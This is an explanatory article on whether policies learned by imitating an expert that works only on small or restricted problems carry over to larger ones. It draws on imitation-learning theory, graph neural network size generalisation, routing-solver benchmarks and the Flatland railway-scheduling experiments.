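# Learning from an expert that works only in small or restricted settings: does the behaviour transfer to larger ones?

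## What a limited-domain expert is and what transfer would mean

Imitation learning methods train a computer program to act by having it copy an expert, which may be a person, another program or a trained model. Many experts perform well only within limits. It is therefore useful to know whether a learner that copies an expert where the expert performs well will also perform well where the expert does not.

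Train scheduling is a simple example. *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, 2020) used a conventional planning program as its expert. The program brought every train to its destination in the settings tested, which had five trains on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. The Swiss Federal Railways run more than 10,000 trains a day over more than 13,000 switches. Rescheduling trains after a breakdown is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. A solver that is perfect for five trains may therefore never finish for several hundred. A learner could copy the solver's decisions on five-train problems and then direct hundreds of trains by itself, but only if it has learned something that applies to train traffic in general, such as holding one train at a switch while another passes, rather than a habit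 that suits only small networks.

### Experts, demonstrations and policies

An agent is anything that acts, such as a train, a robot or a program that plans deliveries. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. A demonstration is a record of the situations an expert met and what the expert did in each. In an example from Santana's *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a person steers a character past obstacles with a keyboard while the computer stores the state of the scene and the command at every step.

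Behavioural cloning is the plainest way to use such records. It treats each recorded pair as a question with a known answer and adjusts the policy until its answers agree with the expert's. In symbols, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise

(1/M) · Σ ℓ(aⱼ, π_θ(sⱼ)),

where M is the number of recorded pairs, sⱼ a situation, aⱼ the expert's action in it, π_θ(sⱼ) the learner's output, and ℓ a penalty for disagreement. With a fixed list of possible actions the usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the learner gives to the expert's choice: zero if the learner is certain of that choice, about 0.69 if it gives it one chance in two. Nothing in the sum measures whether the trains arrive.

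In reinforcement learning (RL), the learner acts by trial and error and receives a reward signal, for instance a small penalty for every step that a train is still under way. RL needs no expert, so the learner can in principle learn on problems of any size. But it may need millions of steps, and when the reward comes only at the end of a long task, it is hard to tell which decision earned it.

The state distribution is how often each situation occurs when a given policy acts in a given environment. Five trains on a small grid mostly meet empty track, whereas two hundred trains may meet queues. Behavioural cloning averages its penalty over the expert's state distribution, so a situation that the expert rarely met has little effect on training, however common it becomes in use. This mismatch between training and use is called covariate shift.

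### Three reasons why an expert may be confined

A limited-domain expert acts well only in some settings. The most familiar reason is computing time. *Learning to Dynamically Coordinate Multi-Robot Teams in Graph Attention Networks* (2019) argues for copying an expert because finding optimal schedules for large problems takes too much computation, but exact methods can solve small problems, which can then serve as training examples.

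How sharp this limit is depends on how good the answers must be. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, simulated a clinic in which about a hundred patients call one after another and a program must assign each to one of four physicians or turn the patient away. Urgent patients tend to call late, and turning one away carries the largest penalty. An expert that planned for every later stage of the booking period was intractable even on small instances, so they left it out. A simpler expert sampled 30 possible futures at each call and chose the action that did best on average. Even with a cap of 30 seconds per decision, it took about 31 hours to complete the tests. A small neural network trained to copy it decided in milliseconds, and its average cost was only 2% higher (1,679 against 1,647). Letting the solver stop each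 demonstration once it was provably within 2% of the optimum gave policies as good as a 1% tolerance did, in about half the training time, but a 10% tolerance gave clearly worse policies.

An expert may also depend on information that the learner will not have when it is used. For the same clinic, Gawas and colleagues built an expert with perfect foresight, which had the full list of future callers. Its average cost was 1,299, the lowest of all. The policy copied from it had to act without the list and cost 2,137, far more than the copy of the 30-futures expert, even though that expert was weaker. The expert with foresight turned away 1.2% of urgent patients, and its copy turned away 15%. This is probably because two moments that look identical to the learner can call for opposite actions from an expert that has the list, so the learner can only compromise between them. More demonstrations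 do not supply the missing list. When Gawas and colleagues queried the same expert again in situations that the learner had reached by itself, a method called DAgger, the cost fell to 1,957, still well above the expert's 1,299.

In other cases the expert is limited by ability. A person may answer school-level physics questions reliably and research-level ones badly, and more time or more facts may not change this. Gawas and colleagues consider people generally unsuitable as experts for complex combinatorial problems for this reason. It is usually clear when a solver has not finished, but a person beyond their competence may give a wrong answer with full confidence, and that answer then enters the training data as if it were right. Grading the learner also becomes harder, because the person who would check its answers to the difficult questions cannot answer those questions themselves.

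### Four senses of "larger"

A "larger" setting can have more agents or objects, such as two hundred trains instead of five. It can also have a bigger map, with more cells, roads or junctions, or a longer task, in which the agent must make more decisions. People often also use the word for conditions that are harder or more varied, such as breakdowns, trains of different speeds or an irregular track layout.

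These do not always increase together, and one can rise as another falls. Adding trains to a fixed grid makes it more crowded. A bigger grid with the same five trains makes journeys longer but may make the trains block each other less. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test problems for learned solvers, sorts its problems into easy and hard by what the best conventional programs can handle. One type is the Steiner tree problem, which seeks the network with the lowest total edge weight that joins a given set of points. Its easy instances are larger (7,565 to 71,184 nodes) than its hard ones (64 to 4,096 nodes), which are difficult because of their structure.

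Route planning shows the same separation in a learner. *BQ-NCO* (2023) presents a neural network, trained on problems of exactly 100 cities, that builds a round trip one city at a time. Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured its optimality gap in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*. This gap is the percentage by which a route is longer than the shortest possible one (or the shortest known, where nobody has proved an optimum). On cities scattered evenly at random, the gap was 0.35% for 100 cities and 2.3% for 1,000. On irregular benchmark maps with fewer than 1,000 cities, it was 5%. The change of layout thus increased the gap more than a tenfold increase in the number of cities did. A claim that a policy "generalises to larger problems" means little unless it specifies which of these quantities grew and which stayed the same.

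### What a fair test needs

The sizes used in training and the sizes used in testing have to appear separately. This sounds too obvious to mention, yet Ba and colleagues criticise the usual practice in routing research on exactly this point: one column of results may mix a single model applied at every size with a set of models, each trained at the size where it was tested. Only the single model gives evidence of size generalisation, meaning good performance on problems larger than any in training, without retraining. The difference can be drastic. Feng and colleagues report that LEHD, another routing network, had published a gap of 0.72% on a standard benchmark. On their own collection the gap was 10% for the easy set and 77% for the hard one, and they put much of the difference down to earlier tests having matched the training conditions. (Their scale stops at 100% and counts a failed run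 as 100%, so the last figure is not quite comparable with the first.)

A test also needs a simple rule as a baseline at the large size. For round trips, one such rule is random insertion, which takes the cities in random order and puts each where it lengthens the tour least. Ba and colleagues compared it with L2C-Insert, a network trained by imitation to make the same kind of insertion. On 10,000 evenly scattered cities, the network had a much smaller gap than random insertion, 7.8% against 14%. On irregular maps of 10,000 to 100,000 cities, the network's gap was larger, 30.9% against 16.4%.

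Researchers disagree about which simple rule to use as a baseline. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, showed that a greedy rule beat a neural network whose developers had advertised it for problems with millions of variables. That network had learned without an expert, but networks that learn from one should also be compared with simple rules. Schuetz (2023) replied that greedy rules do well on the sparse graphs Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had chosen and are not a universal benchmark. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to try more than one rule. In tests by Ba and colleagues, random insertion was much better than always driving to the nearest unvisited city when there was one vehicle without a load limit. When vehicles had limited capacity, random insertion failed on most instances and the nearest-city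 rule was the stronger baseline.

The comparison should include the expert itself, under a stated time limit, wherever it can still run. A solver described as too slow is often only too slow to prove an optimum, and it may still return a good plan if stopped early. Thyssens, Falkner and Dernedde (2023), in *Routing Arena*, complain that studies of learned routing often leave out the strongest conventional programs. The time limit has to be explicit because it can decide the result. *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* (2025) gave learned and conventional solvers equal time and found that with 0.7 seconds a learned solver could do slightly better on some delivery problems. But when the conventional program LKH-3 ran for an average of about four hours per map, in tests by Ba and colleagues, it stayed within 0.1% of the best known tours on maps of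 10,000 to 100,000 cities. For sizes where no optimum is available, *Learning for routing* (2025) recommends using publicly available solutions from recognised heuristics as the reference.

Finally, the comparison should include a learner trained directly at the large size, either by RL or on the answers of an approximate expert. Without it, one cannot tell whether a poor result comes from the move to a larger problem or from a network that would have done no better even if trained on large problems.

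The following invented figures show why the whole set of comparisons matters. The score is the share of trains that arrive on time.

| Method | Small network, 5 trains | Large network, 200 trains |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver, stopped after ten minutes | 100% | 84% |
| Policy copied from the solver on 5 trains | 96% | 88% |
| Simple rule: shortest route, first come, first served | 75% | 92% |
| Policy trained by RL on 200 trains | not tested | 95% |

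On the large network, a simple rule that involves no learning does better than the copied policy. The top two rows alone would make the copied policy look successful, because it handles forty times as many trains, loses eight points and overtakes its own expert. Suppose that the small network has single track, where trains block each other head-on, and the large one has double track nearly everywhere. The large problem would then be easier despite having more trains and a bigger map, and the copied policy would be overfitting to the expert by still holding trains back at junctions where nothing is coming. The bottom row shows that a learner can score 95% on the large network, seven points more than the copied policy.

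### Matching the expert and exceeding it

Two claims about imitation learning seem to contradict each other. The first is that a learner cannot be better than the expert it imitates. Ba and colleagues write that supervised learning is bounded by the quality of the solutions it imitates and is unlikely to surpass the solver that produced them. *Artificial Intelligence for Operations Research* (2024) adds that an expert who favours short-term benefits may produce a short-sighted learner. The second claim is that a learner can handle problems its expert cannot. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that a learner can scale to problems "far larger than those the expert could practically handle", but they say in the same passage that it is not generally meant to outperform the expert in solution quality.

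The two claims are compatible because they concern different settings. Exceeding the expert in familiar settings would mean finding better five-train schedules than the solver does, which is impossible if the solver's schedules are already optimal. Matching the expert's quality in new settings would mean producing two-hundred-train schedules about as good as the solver would produce with unlimited time. For that, the pattern behind the demonstrations must still hold, which only a test can establish, but the learner doesn't have to improve on any demonstration. Beating an expert that has run out of time is a weaker result than either, as the invented table shows.

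When an expert has privileged information, the learner should be judged against the best policy that uses only the learner's information, rather than against the expert. In the clinic, perfect foresight achieved a cost of 1,299, but no receptionist without the list of future callers could be expected to match that. Judged against the best policy without such a list, the copy of the 30-futures expert did well, with a cost of 1,679.

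## Why copied behaviour might carry over, and how it can fail

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis argue that a learner can handle problems far larger than its expert can. They point out that the expert is typically an algorithm tailored to particular instances or tied to assumptions in its design, while the learner acquires a general mapping from situations to actions. For example, a trained policy takes in the situation around one train and outputs an action, instead of searching through combinations of decisions as an exact train scheduler does, and this is no harder for the two-hundredth train than for the fifth. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis add that a policy that has learned the patterns in an expert's behaviour should also cope better with situations the expert never covered, as long as these have a similar structure.

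The part about speed is uncontroversial, at least for policies that take in a fixed-size view, since they always produce some action on a large problem, even where the solver produces nothing. Whether that action is any good depends on how similar the large problem's structure is to that of the small ones. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis cite no experiment where they make the claim, and they are more careful in a companion paper, *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where they write that copied policies mimic the expert "potentially in similar but different settings". The similarity required can be stated more precisely.

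### A condition under which transfer is certain

Let an agent's view be everything within r steps of it, including track, walls and other agents, together with the direction of its destination. A local policy chooses actions using only this view. Suppose three things are true. First, the right action depends only on the view, so that a single local policy f does well at every problem size, and the expert follows f on small problems. Second, every view that arises when agents follow f on large problems also occurs in the small demonstrations. Third, the learner's policy is local and gives the expert's action for every view in the demonstrations.

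Then the learner does exactly as well as f on large problems. At the first step of a large problem, each agent has a view that also occurred in some small demonstration, so the learner gives it the same action as f would. The next state is therefore the one f would have produced. The views in that state also arise under f, so the same reasoning applies to every later step, however large the problem is.

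Researchers who train path-finding policies with a local view rely on something close to this condition, but no realistic training set meets it in full. For example, a five-by-five window centred on the agent contains 24 other cells. If each can be free, blocked or occupied, there are 3²⁴ possible views, or about 282 billion. The network has to generalise to nearly all of them from the views in its training set, and only testing can show whether it does so correctly.

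Views must also occur often enough. Let p(v) be the share of decisions made in view v on small problems, q(v) the share on large ones, and e(v) the learner's error rate in that view. If no view is more than k times as common on large problems as on small ones, then

Σ q(v)·e(v) ≤ k · Σ p(v)·e(v) = kε,

where ε is the error rate on small problems. A learner that errs in 1% of its decisions on small networks could err in up to 20% of them on large ones if its mistakes all fall in one kind of queue that is twenty times as common there.

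The condition fails altogether when the fact that determines the right action lies outside the learner's view. Suppose a robot is on the north side of a wall, with its goal directly to the south and a single opening at either the east or the west end. The robot can see five cells in each direction. If the wall is nine cells wide, a robot in front of its middle sees both ends, and a learner that copies an expert on such maps will go the right way every time. If the wall is 101 cells wide, the robot sees only wall on both sides, wherever the opening is, so any fixed response to that view is wrong on one of the two maps.

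A wrong guess can trap the robot. Suppose the policy has no memory and goes east whenever it sees plain wall. If the east end is closed, the robot turns back and walks west until the end is out of view. It then sees plain wall and turns east again, repeating the loop without ever getting through. A robot with memory could try one end and then the other, but an expert with the whole map never needs to turn back, so its demonstrations contain no example of this kind of search.

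### Small demonstrations fit more than one rule

Even if the right action is local, the demonstrations do not determine the right rule, f. Let g be a rule that acts like f when there are at most 20 trains and sends every train the wrong way when there are more. The two rules agree on every demonstration with five trains, so behavioural cloning gives both a penalty of zero. They also agree on every new test with five trains, but they differ on every problem with two hundred. If a learner ends up with f rather than g, the reason must be the form of the learner's network, the training procedure or some information about large problems.

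*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons to take the problem seriously, even if one objects that g is too perverse for any sensible training procedure to find and that a local policy cannot count the trains in the whole network. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as switches joined by track. In each layer of a graph neural network, every node combines its own numbers with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. The same neural network can therefore run on a graph of any size, and after d layers a node's output can depend only on what lies within d steps of it.

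Yehudai and colleagues use a "d-pattern" to describe exactly what a network's output at a node can depend on. If all nodes start out alike, a node's 1-pattern is its number of neighbours. Its 2-pattern also records how many neighbours each of those neighbours has, and so on outwards. A network with d layers gives the same output for any two nodes with the same d-pattern, which is what the argument for transfer needs. But a network with two more layers can produce any chosen output for each pattern separately. Suppose every large graph contains some pattern that is absent from the small ones. Then for any task that a d-layer network can solve, another network, at most three layers deeper, is perfect on all the small graphs and arbitrarily wrong on all the large ones. This second network is a version of g that does not need to count trains, because the unfamiliar pattern shows that the graph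 is large.

For example, a network can count the edges in a graph by adding up every node's number of neighbours and halving the total, which is correct at any size. Another network can do the same for nodes with up to, say, ten neighbours but output meaningless values for nodes with more.

Yehudai and colleagues proved that training a one-layer network to count edges, on graphs with too little variety, leads with probability one to a solution that does not generalise. They also ran experiments in which a network with fixed random weights supplied the correct answers, so a solution that worked for all sizes was certain to exist. A second network learned from random graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, in which each pair of nodes had a 30% chance of an edge. Its error on small graphs was practically zero. On graphs of up to 150 nodes with the same 30% chance, the error grew with size, as did a typical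 node's number of neighbours, from about 13 to 45. When they lowered the chance of an edge so that nodes kept the same number of neighbours, the network did much better on larger graphs. Most of the added error therefore came from the change in the number of neighbours rather than from the number of nodes.

Real data fit this account only loosely. Yehudai and colleagues trained on the smallest half of the graphs in each of seven collections of molecules and social networks, then tested on the largest tenth. Accuracy was 7 to 15 percentage points lower on large graphs than on small ones in five collections, but no lower in the other two. They also measured how much the local patterns of small and large graphs differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was only 0.16 in two collections of chemical compounds, yet accuracy was still almost ten points lower on the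 large graphs. In a collection of proteins, accuracy was no lower even though the difference was 0.48.

When an expert cannot label large problems, one remedy is to first train the network to describe the neighbourhoods in both small and large graphs, which needs no expert, and then train it on the labelled small graphs. This raised average accuracy on large graphs from 63.5% to 67.5%, compared with 70% on small ones.

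### How errors add up over a longer task

In these experiments the network gave one answer per graph. A policy that acts over many steps has more chances to fail on larger problems, because they usually take longer. Suppose that at every step a learner has a 1% chance of a fatal error, such as sending a train onto a single track where another is coming the other way. It completes a 50-step task with probability 0.99⁵⁰, about 61%, and a 500-step task with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, about 0.7%. To reach 61% on the longer task, it would have to cut its error rate to 0.1% per step.

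In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell proved a general bound on such compounding errors. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert in situations from the expert's own runs. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost. The square arises because the learner has about T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε, and after a mistake it may be in situations that no demonstration covers and pay the full cost for up to T remaining steps. With ε at 1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 25 over 50 steps. Over 500 steps it allows 2,500, which is more than the whole task can cost, so it guarantees nothing.

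This is a worst case, although in some problems the damage does grow this fast. The damage is smaller when an agent can recover from its mistakes, and the most influential improvement on behavioural cloning makes use of this.

### Asking the expert again

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". As in behavioural cloning, the learner first trains on a record of the expert's actions. Then the learner acts, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. The method adds these answers to the earlier data, retrains the learner on everything and repeats the process. At the end, it keeps the policy that does best in validation. The training data therefore come to include situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to, and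 how the expert would recover from them.

With enough rounds, the bound becomes

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If a wrong turn adds at most three steps, then u = 3, and a 1% error rate over 500 steps adds about 15 steps plus the constant. If two trains have met head-on and neither can reverse, even the expert cannot fix this, so u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than the one for behavioural cloning.

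The main obstacle to using DAgger with a limited-domain expert is that the expert must supply actions for the new states the learner reaches. A solver that cannot finish a problem with two hundred trains cannot supply an action for a state the learner reaches in that problem. DAgger can still correct the learner's drift on small problems, but it can help on large ones only if someone finds a way to reduce each state to one the expert can handle, for instance by hiding an object from the expert.

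More recent theory suggests that behavioural cloning is less fragile than the T² bound implies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the usual −ln p penalty. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, they proved that, except with a small probability δ,

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

J now stands for reward, so higher is better. R is the largest total reward possible in a run, |Π| is the number of policies training chooses from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The number of steps does not appear in the formula. With 12 million candidate policies, δ at 5% and 1,000 demonstrations, the learner loses at most 16% of R, whether a run takes 50 steps or 500. If every step can bring a reward, R and the possible loss both grow in proportion to the length of the task, not to its square.

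The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, both pass through the same situations. The chance that a run contains any disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so expert demonstrations are enough to estimate it. The older argument estimated this chance by multiplying the error rate per step by the number of steps, T, which gives too high a figure when the mistakes are concentrated in a few runs.

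This result requires the expert's policy to be among those the learner can choose from, and the learner to use the same parameters at every step, as almost all modern networks do. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, its shortfall again grows with the square of the run's length. The same can happen if the expert acts partly at random. Foster and colleagues show that interactive methods such as DAgger have no general advantage when the conditions hold, but accept that these methods probably help in practice, where the conditions often fail. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run.

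None of this establishes transfer from small problems to large ones, because each bound assumes a single environment. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, the n demonstrations are complete runs, of the same length and in the same environment as the runs used to judge the learner. The error rate in DAgger's bound is likewise the rate in the environment where the learner will act. A limited-domain expert supplies 50-step runs on small maps, and a bigger map is a different environment with its own state distribution. Even the calculation with a 1% error rate per step is optimistic, since it assumes that the rate stays the same on the larger problem. If the rate rose to 3%, the chance of completing 500 steps would be about one in four million.

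In *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, Chae, Han and colleagues (2022) trained policies in physics simulations to imitate an expert under normal gravity, then varied the gravity or the mass of the simulated body. Performance fell severely as conditions moved away from those in training. To remedy this, they let the learner practise in several environments, for instance with gravity at 50%, 100% and 150% of normal, each with its own expert. The resulting policies were much more robust, including under conditions between the sampled ones. For problem size, the same remedy can use only the sizes at which the expert still works. Demonstrations with five, ten and fifteen trains may well discourage habits that suit only five, but a problem with two hundred trains is far outside that range.

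### Ways of overfitting to the expert

So far, a mistake has meant any disagreement with the expert. But a learner can agree with the expert nearly all the time and still have learned the wrong thing. This can happen in several ways, which need different tests.

The crudest failure is memorising layouts. If all the demonstrations come from twenty small networks, the learner may recognise the network and recall the route. Testing on new networks of the same size is enough to reveal this, and the obvious fix is to train on a wider variety of networks.

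Copied habits are harder to detect. Suppose two routes are equally short and the solver always returns the one that comes first in its list. With five trains this does no harm, and the learner has to copy the preference to reduce its penalty. With two hundred trains, the same preference may send every train down one track and leave the other empty. Tests on new small networks will not reveal the problem, because the habit is harmless there. Making the expert choose at random between equally good actions helps, because it leaves no consistent preference to copy.

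A learner may also rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right action. Suppose the recorded view from a train driver's cab includes a lamp that lights up whenever the brakes are on. Braking lasts for several steps, so the lamp predicts the driver's next action well, and a policy that brakes when the lamp is on will score well on the recordings. When this policy drives the train, it never starts braking, because the lamp stays off until the brakes are on. De Haan and colleagues (2019) call this error causal confusion. More recordings of the same kind do not remove it, since the lamp and the brakes go together in all of them. Letting the learner drive reveals it, even on a small problem.

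A different failure is familiar from the clinic, where the expert knew the future callers and its copy did not. Weihs, Jain and colleagues, in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, use the term "imitation gap" for the resulting difference between the two policies. It is not overfitting in the strict sense, because the learner may be making the best possible prediction from what it observes. They prove that if training succeeds perfectly, the learner's policy for an observation o is

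π(o) = E[π_expert(s) | o],

the average of what the expert does in all the situations s that look like o. An average of good actions can be a bad policy. In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. The first opens only with a code, which the agent can learn by trial and error, and always pays 1. One of the other three pays 2 and the remaining two cost 2 each, and the good door changes at random from one episode to the next. An expert that knows the good door opens it every time and earns 2. A learner without this knowledge finds that the expert opens each of the three unlocked doors equally often, so it picks one of them at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. It never tries the first door, since the expert never did.

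In another of their examples, the gap depends on the size of the problem. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor, and the goal is at one of the two ends. The expert knows which end, but the learner can see only a few cells. If the corridor is short enough for the learner to see both ends from the start, there is no gap. In a long corridor, a learner that imitates the expert moves left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view. If the corridor extends 50 cells each way and the learner sees one cell, this random walk takes about 2,400 steps on average to bring an end into view. The expert reaches the goal in 50 steps. An agent with the same limited view as the learner that walked to one end, and turned back if the goal was not there, would need 99 steps on average. The long wall example has the same structure. An expert and a learner can therefore have equivalent information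 on every small problem but very different information on large ones, and tests on small problems would not reveal the difference.

### Continuing with reinforcement learning

A common remedy for all these failures is to start with imitation and then continue training with RL. Weihs and colleagues see the imitation gap as a theoretical justification for this. In the corridor, a reward for reaching the goal quickly would favour walking to one end and turning back, a behaviour that appears in no demonstration. In the companion paper on going beyond the expert, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis combine imitation with RL. Their method relies less on the expert's data where the learner's experience suggests it can get better results. It earned up to 130% more reward than DQN, a standard RL method.

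Reward can correct behaviour on large problems only if it can be measured on them. For trains this is easy in principle, because a program can count late arrivals among two hundred trains without knowing the best schedule. The learner still needs a simulator of the large network and enough attempts to learn from. Reward can't correct the behaviour when nobody can judge the result at the larger size, as may happen with questions beyond a human expert's ability.

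Imitation can also be a bad starting point. In the example with the doors, Weihs and colleagues point out that RL after imitation is strictly worse than RL alone. The learner must first abandon the three unlocked doors and then find the right code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long. To avoid this, their method, ADVISOR, trains an auxiliary network to predict the expert's action from the learner's observations. Where the prediction is close to what the expert does, the learner imitates the expert, and elsewhere it learns mainly from reward. Across a range of navigation and grid tasks, this did better than imitation alone, RL alone, or one followed by the other. However, ADVISOR needs the expert's action in every training situation, so with a limited-domain expert it can be trained only on problems small enough for the expert to solve.

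## Train scheduling in Flatland

Flatland is a simplified railway simulator that the Swiss Federal Railways developed with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. It models rescheduling, where some trains break down mid-journey and a controller has to decide which routes the others should now take and which train goes first at each switch. Mohanty and colleagues introduced Flatland because the railway's full physical simulation was too slow for testing many new ideas.

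### What a train observes

The network is a grid of cells, some of which contain track, and each cell has room for one train. At every time step a train can go forward, turn left, turn right, stop or carry on as before. A train has at most two ways to continue, and between switches it can only move on or wait, so most steps involve no real decision. Trains cannot reverse except at dead ends, so if two meet head-on on a single track, neither can move for the rest of the run. This is called a deadlock, and other trains may get stuck behind it.

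Most learners in Flatland receive a "tree observation" as input. It uses nine numbers to describe the track from the train's position to the next switch, dead end or destination. These include the distance to the nearest other train, the number of oncoming trains and the shortest remaining distance to the destination. It describes each branch beyond the switch in the same way, up to a fixed depth, with placeholder values for branches that do not exist. Each node has places for four branches, so a tree of depth two always has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 nodes, or 189 numbers, whether the map is 25 cells wide or 300.

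A policy trained on this input can therefore run on a map of any size. Flatland's global observation describes every cell, so it grows with the map, and an ordinary network built for one map size cannot accept observations from a map of another size.

Flatland calculates the remaining distance in the tree observation from the whole map, so, unlike the robot at the long wall, a train never has to guess which branch is the shortest way to its destination. But the observation leaves out trains beyond the last nodes of the tree. In larger networks, the input keeps the same form, but journeys are longer and more trains may share a stretch of track, so some of the values may be new to a policy trained on small maps.

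### Copying a solver on small maps

Mohanty and colleagues hoped that a learner could learn the skill of conventional solvers and apply it to problems larger than those in the demonstrations. AIcrowd's *Imitation Learning Training*, a guide for competitors, states that the trained policy can be used in larger environments.

They preferred a method called DQfD (deep Q-learning from demonstrations) to DAgger because it can improve on the demonstrations. They considered this essential for large networks, where they expected solvers to fail. DQfD trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. It minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

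λ₁ · L_RL + λ₂ · L_imitation.

The first is the usual loss in RL of this kind. It compares Q(s, a) with the reward that the learner actually received, plus its best estimate for the situation that followed. The second, in the original version by Hester and colleagues, is

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E),

where a_E is the expert's action and m(a) is zero for that action and a positive constant for all others. Suppose the expert stopped at a switch, but the network expects a total reward of −30 from stopping and −29 from going on. If the constant is 1, the imitation loss is (−29 + 1) − (−30) = 2, and training continues to raise the estimate for stopping relative to the other until stopping leads by at least 1. The first loss needs no expert, so in principle training could continue on networks that are too large for the solver.

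Mohanty and colleagues combined a loss of this type with Ape-X, an RL method that stores past experience and learns from samples of it. A quarter of each sample came from the solver's demonstrations and the rest from the learner's own attempts. They also tried two forms of pure imitation. MARWIL copies recorded actions and can give more weight to those that turned out better than expected. "Online imitation" trained a small network on the solver's actions while the solver was running, so it did not depend on a limited set of recordings.

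All these experiments used five trains on maps of 25 by 25 cells, where the solver was perfect. Mohanty and colleagues trained each learner three times with different random seeds and tested each resulting policy on 50 new episodes. PPO in the table below is another standard RL method.

| Method | Source of training data | Trains that arrived | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
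| Ape-X with 25% demonstrations | solver and own attempts | 86.0% | 1.4 |
| PPO | own attempts | 81.3% | 5.9 |
| Ape-X | own attempts | 80.9% | 5.5 |
| Online imitation | solver | 80.0% | 3.3 |
| MARWIL | solver | 72.4% | 3.3 |
| PPO with online imitation | solver and own attempts | 71.5% | 4.0 |
| Shortest path, no learning | none | 67.2% | not given |
| Ape-X with demonstrations only | solver | 22.9% | 11.8 |

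The mixture of demonstrations and RL did best, but its lead over plain Ape-X was only about five points, which is within one standard deviation of plain Ape-X's results, and there were only three runs of each. The mixture also trained for a billion steps, while the pure RL methods trained for 15 million. Even if the billion counts each of the five trains separately, the mixture had about 13 times as much experience. The demonstrations may have helped, but longer training could account for some or all of the gain.

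Adding demonstrations did not always help. PPO with online imitation, which chose at random between imitation and RL for each episode, did worse than either alone. Mohanty and colleagues adapted this mix from PRIMAL, a method for robots that share a map. They suggest that training for longer and gradually reducing the share of imitation might improve it. For Ape-X with demonstrations only, they give a completion rate of 10% in their text and 22.9% in their table. Even the higher figure is hardly better than the 22.4% achieved by always choosing the forward action. One likely reason is that the solver's records never show what happens after a bad action, so nothing corrects the network when it overestimates the value of one.

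The main limitation is that the test maps, though new, were no larger than the training maps and had the same number of trains. The experiments show that a policy can learn from a solver and then handle unfamiliar networks of the same size. They did not test the hope that it could also handle larger ones.

Completion rates fell even on new maps of the same size. PPO brought 94.8% of trains to their destinations in training and 81.3% in the test. The drop was much larger for learners that received a "global density map", which estimates for every cell how many trains will soon pass through it. Their completion rate fell from 57.9% to 34.4%, about half the shortest-path rule's rate. Mohanty and colleagues suspect that these learners memorised the track layouts, since the density map reveals the layout, which is mostly missing from the tree observation.

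### How far the solvers scaled

The 2020 Flatland competition did test large networks. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers prepared 41 tests of ten maps each, ranging from one train on a 25-by-25-cell map to 6,256 trains on a 314-by-314-cell map. Each entry worked through the tests in order for up to eight hours, but had to stop earlier if fewer than a quarter of the trains arrived in any test. Each map was worth up to one point, depending on how soon the trains arrived.

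The organisers supplied demonstrations from the winning solver of the 2019 competition, but the three learned entries that Laurent and colleagues describe in detail relied on reinforcement learning. The competition therefore provides evidence about how learned policies perform on larger problems, not about imitation. Nearly all of the four leading entries they compare, one solver and three learners, scored very well on the early tests. Scores began to fall around the tenth test, when each new test began to add eight trains instead of one.

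The best learned entry, from the team JBR_HSE, attempted 336 maps and brought 78.5% of the trains to their destinations. By the end it was running networks with about a thousand trains, although the team had trained it on relatively small ones and warned that its performance might decline with size. The second-best learned entry had a higher completion rate, 88.1%, but ran out of time after 229 maps, the largest of which had 181 trains. The winning entry, a solver, attempted 363 maps and brought 98.6% of the trains to their destinations.

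Li, Chen and colleagues, who developed the program, describe it in *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning*. They first tried a search method that finds optimal plans, but it struggled with a few dozen trains. They then used prioritised planning, which puts the trains in order, plans the fastest route for the first, then the fastest route for the second that avoids the first, and so on. Each search plans for only one train, so it is fast, but the overall plan is usually not optimal. On small and medium-sized networks, the program used spare time to replan a few trains at a time and kept any changes that reduced total travel time.

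Even so, planning became slow on the largest networks, because later trains had to avoid thousands of existing routes. In one test with 3,256 trains, planning took about a hundred-thousandth of a second for each of the first trains and more than 34 seconds for one of the last. Li and colleagues therefore had the program plan some trains at the start and the rest while those were moving. When a train broke down, the others still passed through each cell in the planned order, which prevented new deadlocks.

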